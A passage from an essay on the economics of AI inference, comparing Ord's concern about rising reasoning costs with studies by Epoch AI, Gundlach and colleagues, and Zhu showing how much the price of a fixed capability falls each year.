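Ord thinks the cost of running models changes the economics of AI. He says the leading companies already spend more on this than on training, so making answers 30 times as long is expensive, and the expense grows with the number of customers. As returns from reinforcement learning fall, he expects most further gains from reasoning to require orders of magnitude more tokens. According to the summary in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, another essay in his series, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, argues that the cost of agents' work may be growing even faster than the length of the tasks they can do.

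In February 2026, Epoch AI replied that the cost of any given level of capability falls quickly. Besides distillation, the reasons it gives are cheaper ways to generate each token, better hardware, and training models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.

Its main example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27 percent of them. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given score generally falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

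A fall of that size would delay the break-even. If the product still gives a billion answers a day and the original saving is held fixed, a steady fivefold yearly fall in the extra cost of each answer moves the break-even from 150 days to about 240, and a tenfold fall moves it to about 440. If the cost falls more than about 12-fold a year, the total extra cost never reaches the saving. But if the number of answers grows as fast as the cost of each one falls, the break-even stays at 150 days.

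Epoch AI cautions that models may need some minimum size to be generally capable, which would eventually slow the fall. It adds that heavily distilled models seem more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest, so part of the measured saving may not carry over to ordinary work. It also says that its earlier estimates of price trends are poor evidence here because they did not account for reasoning models.

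Ord is mostly concerned with the best model available at any time, while Epoch AI is concerned with a fixed level of ability. The best available model can become more expensive even as the cost of a given level of ability falls.

### What prices show

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, found both trends. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used on a benchmark by the lowest available price per token. The data run from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted this equation:

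log(price of running the benchmark) = a + b × log(odds of a right answer) + c × years

The constant c gives the yearly change in price for a fixed score. The calculation counts all the tokens, so a reasoning model with cheap tokens and very long answers does not look cheaper than it is. The main results include only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

For a fixed score, the price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7-fold on Mock AIME and 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. The SWE-bench figure comes from 13 price points, and its interval includes the possibility that the price did not fall. The rate also varied with the score. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

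Over the same period, the cost of running the best-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain this with an example in which the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times more inference, so the best score costs ten times more than before.

They also measured how quickly scores improved when the cost of running the benchmark was fixed. Progress on GPQA Diamond was about half as fast, so much of the improvement came with higher spending. Progress on Mock AIME slowed by only about 15 percent, which is surprising because Ord's analysis of Claude found that nearly all the gain on that benchmark came from longer answers. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning made models better at mathematics without directly raising inference costs. Another likely reason is that they fixed the cost in dollars rather than the number of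 tokens, so the same budget paid for more reasoning as tokens became cheaper.

Prices are an imperfect guide to compute, because they also fall when competition reduces profits. To allow for this, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, which any provider can sell, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. The remaining fall, from better methods, was about threefold a year. In the break-even example, a threefold fall in FLOP per answer would make the saving last about 200 days.

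In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) finds a much slower decline in the market as a whole. Zhu compares the list prices of models with different capabilities to calculate how the price per token changes at constant capability. That price fell by about 40 percent a year, a factor of 1.7, between January 2025 and July 2026. The average list price rose slightly, so the whole decline came from better models going on sale at similar prices.

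Part of the difference is that Gundlach and colleagues follow the cheapest models at each score, while Zhu averages over the market. But in Zhu's data, even the lowest price among models above a fixed capability level fell only 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year, close to the slowest decline on GPQA Diamond.

A study that covers only a year or two can also miss the trend or exaggerate it. In Zhu's index, half of the fall came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek's R1 and GPT-5 mini entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. Leaving out the February drop lowers the annual rate of decline from 40 to 35 percent, and adding August 2026 raises it to 52 percent, though August's prices come from a different kind of source.

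For a reasoning model, the price of a completed task is more useful than the price of a token. Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen after adjusting for quality, but his test was weak. It used token counts measured once, in July or August 2026, and assumed that each model had used the same number in earlier months. It also covered only 14 of the 87 models that had set the lowest cost in a dataset by Emberson and Roodman. Emberson and Roodman let the model, the reasoning setting and the token limit vary, and estimated that the cost of completing tasks had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu's result does not test that estimate. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a September 2026 Epoch AI article by Roodman and Lynette Bye, gives the same rate.

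| Measure | Period | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark run at a fixed GPQA Diamond score (Gundlach and colleagues) | April 2024 to November 2025 | Falls 5.3-fold (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) |
| Benchmark run at a fixed Mock AIME score (same study) | Same | Falls 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) |
| Benchmark run with the best-scoring model (same study) | Same | Rises 3- to 18-fold |
| Token at fixed capability (Zhu) | January 2025 to July 2026 | Falls 1.7-fold (95% interval 1.1 to 2.4) |
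| Completed task (Emberson and Roodman) | Since 2023 | Falls about 13-fold |

Epoch AI's reply is therefore right for customers who have a fixed job and switch to the cheapest model that can do it. Customers who always want the best model do face the problem that concerns Ord, because their spending per question has grown faster than prices have fallen.

Many businesses seem to be moving toward cheaper models. Fortune (2026) reports data from Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, showing that the average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents in September. Between early August and September, frontier models' share of use fell from 53 to 45 percent. Some of the fall in price may therefore reflect a move to weaker models, so it does not measure how much the price of the same level of ability changed.

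Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that this division will grow. If demand for agents with long contexts exceeds the supply of chips, the best models will become more expensive to use and everyday users will move to smaller ones, which may soon be as capable as today's best models. Higher prices for long chains would also give developers of the best models a reason to return to larger pretraining runs, because a model that needs fewer tokens per answer would then save them more money.
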